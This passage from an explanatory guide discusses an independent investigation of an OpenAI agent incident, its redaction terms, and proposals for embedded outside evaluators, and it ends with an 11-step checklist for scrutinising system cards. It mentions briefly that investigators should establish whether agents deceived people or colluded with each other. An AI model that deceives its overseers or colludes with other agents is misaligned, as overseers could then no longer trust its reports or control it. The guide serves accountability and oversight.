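OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the terms. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version they gave the company. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their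 substantive conclusions. Admitting this goes against their interest in looking independent, which makes the rest of the report easier to trust.

One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The joint report is calmer, possibly because three authors had to agree on it or because they changed some of its tone after hearing from OpenAI. Reading both gives a better sense of how worried the investigators were.

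A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objects that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents. The criticism of OpenAI's right to remove material is fair. But OpenAI extended the two-day visit twice and supplied more data when the investigators pointed out gaps. OpenAI (2026) had also announced the assessment in an update to its first disclosure on 29 July, the day the visit began, so it could not have quietly dropped the investigation if it disliked the findings.

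Nothing in the two reports shows that OpenAI said something it did not believe. The phrase about hindsight may understate what its staff knew. To settle that, an investigator would need the messages staff exchanged around 26 May and 27 June, which would help more than further comparison of the published texts.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the commitment. Such evaluators could see planned tests before the results came in and notice if a result was left out of the system cards, so they might detect all four signs.

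Whether they do will depend on their terms, and METR's ideas about investigating incidents are a useful guide. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether a particular part of the training caused the behaviour. They should also judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, far longer than six days.

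Readers can judge the September promises by asking who the evaluators are, who pays them, whether they can see every test, and whether they can publish without permission. Dong's contract for the Synthroid trial shows why the freedom to publish matters. A company's promise should not make anyone more confident in its system cards until the company has answered these questions and an evaluator has published something the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

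### How to check a new system card

Someone without special access can still do a useful check in a few days:

1. **Choose the decision.** Write down who is deciding what, such as a regulator considering whether to allow a release. This determines which results are unwelcome.
2. **Save the documents.** Keep dated copies of the system card, the developer's safety policy and the card for its previous model, since companies sometimes revise them.
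3. **Sort the results before studying the caveats.** Mark each result as welcome, unwelcome or neutral for that decision. If possible, ask someone else to list the caveats without seeing the marks.
4. **Apply the swap test.** For each caveat on an unwelcome result, find the welcome results it would weaken as much, and check whether it appears there too. Set aside caveats that really do apply in only one direction.
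5. **Estimate how much each caveat matters.** Work out how large the flaw would have to be to change the conclusion. If the card does not give enough information for this, note which figure is missing.
6. **Look for changed choices.** Compare the tests, model versions, settings and thresholds with those the developer announced earlier. Record whether it explained each change and reported the old analysis as well.
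7. **Look for missing tests.** List the tests in the previous card and those the safety policy promises, then see which are absent. Check the dates of any incidents the card describes.
8. **Find other accounts.** Search for results from outside evaluators, court documents and statements by staff. Make sure that they concern the same claim and the same model at about the same time.
9. **Write down the best innocent explanation.** For each apparent sign, say what evidence would support that explanation and what would count against it. A test may be missing because every recent model gets full marks on it, for example, and earlier scores would show whether that is plausible.
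10. **Ask the developer before publishing a judgment.** Quote the passage, describe the problem and request the missing figure, date or comparison, without speculating about motives. Allow a reasonable time to reply, perhaps two weeks. Dhar and colleagues recommend that developers name a team to handle such challenges and publish deadlines for its answers. If there is no such team, write to the people responsible for the card.
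11. **Publish only what the evidence supports.** Include the developer's reply, or say that it did not give one, and list the checks that found nothing wrong. If the evidence is limited to the card itself, say that it probably understates a particular risk, and correct the judgment if the developer later supplies the missing figure.
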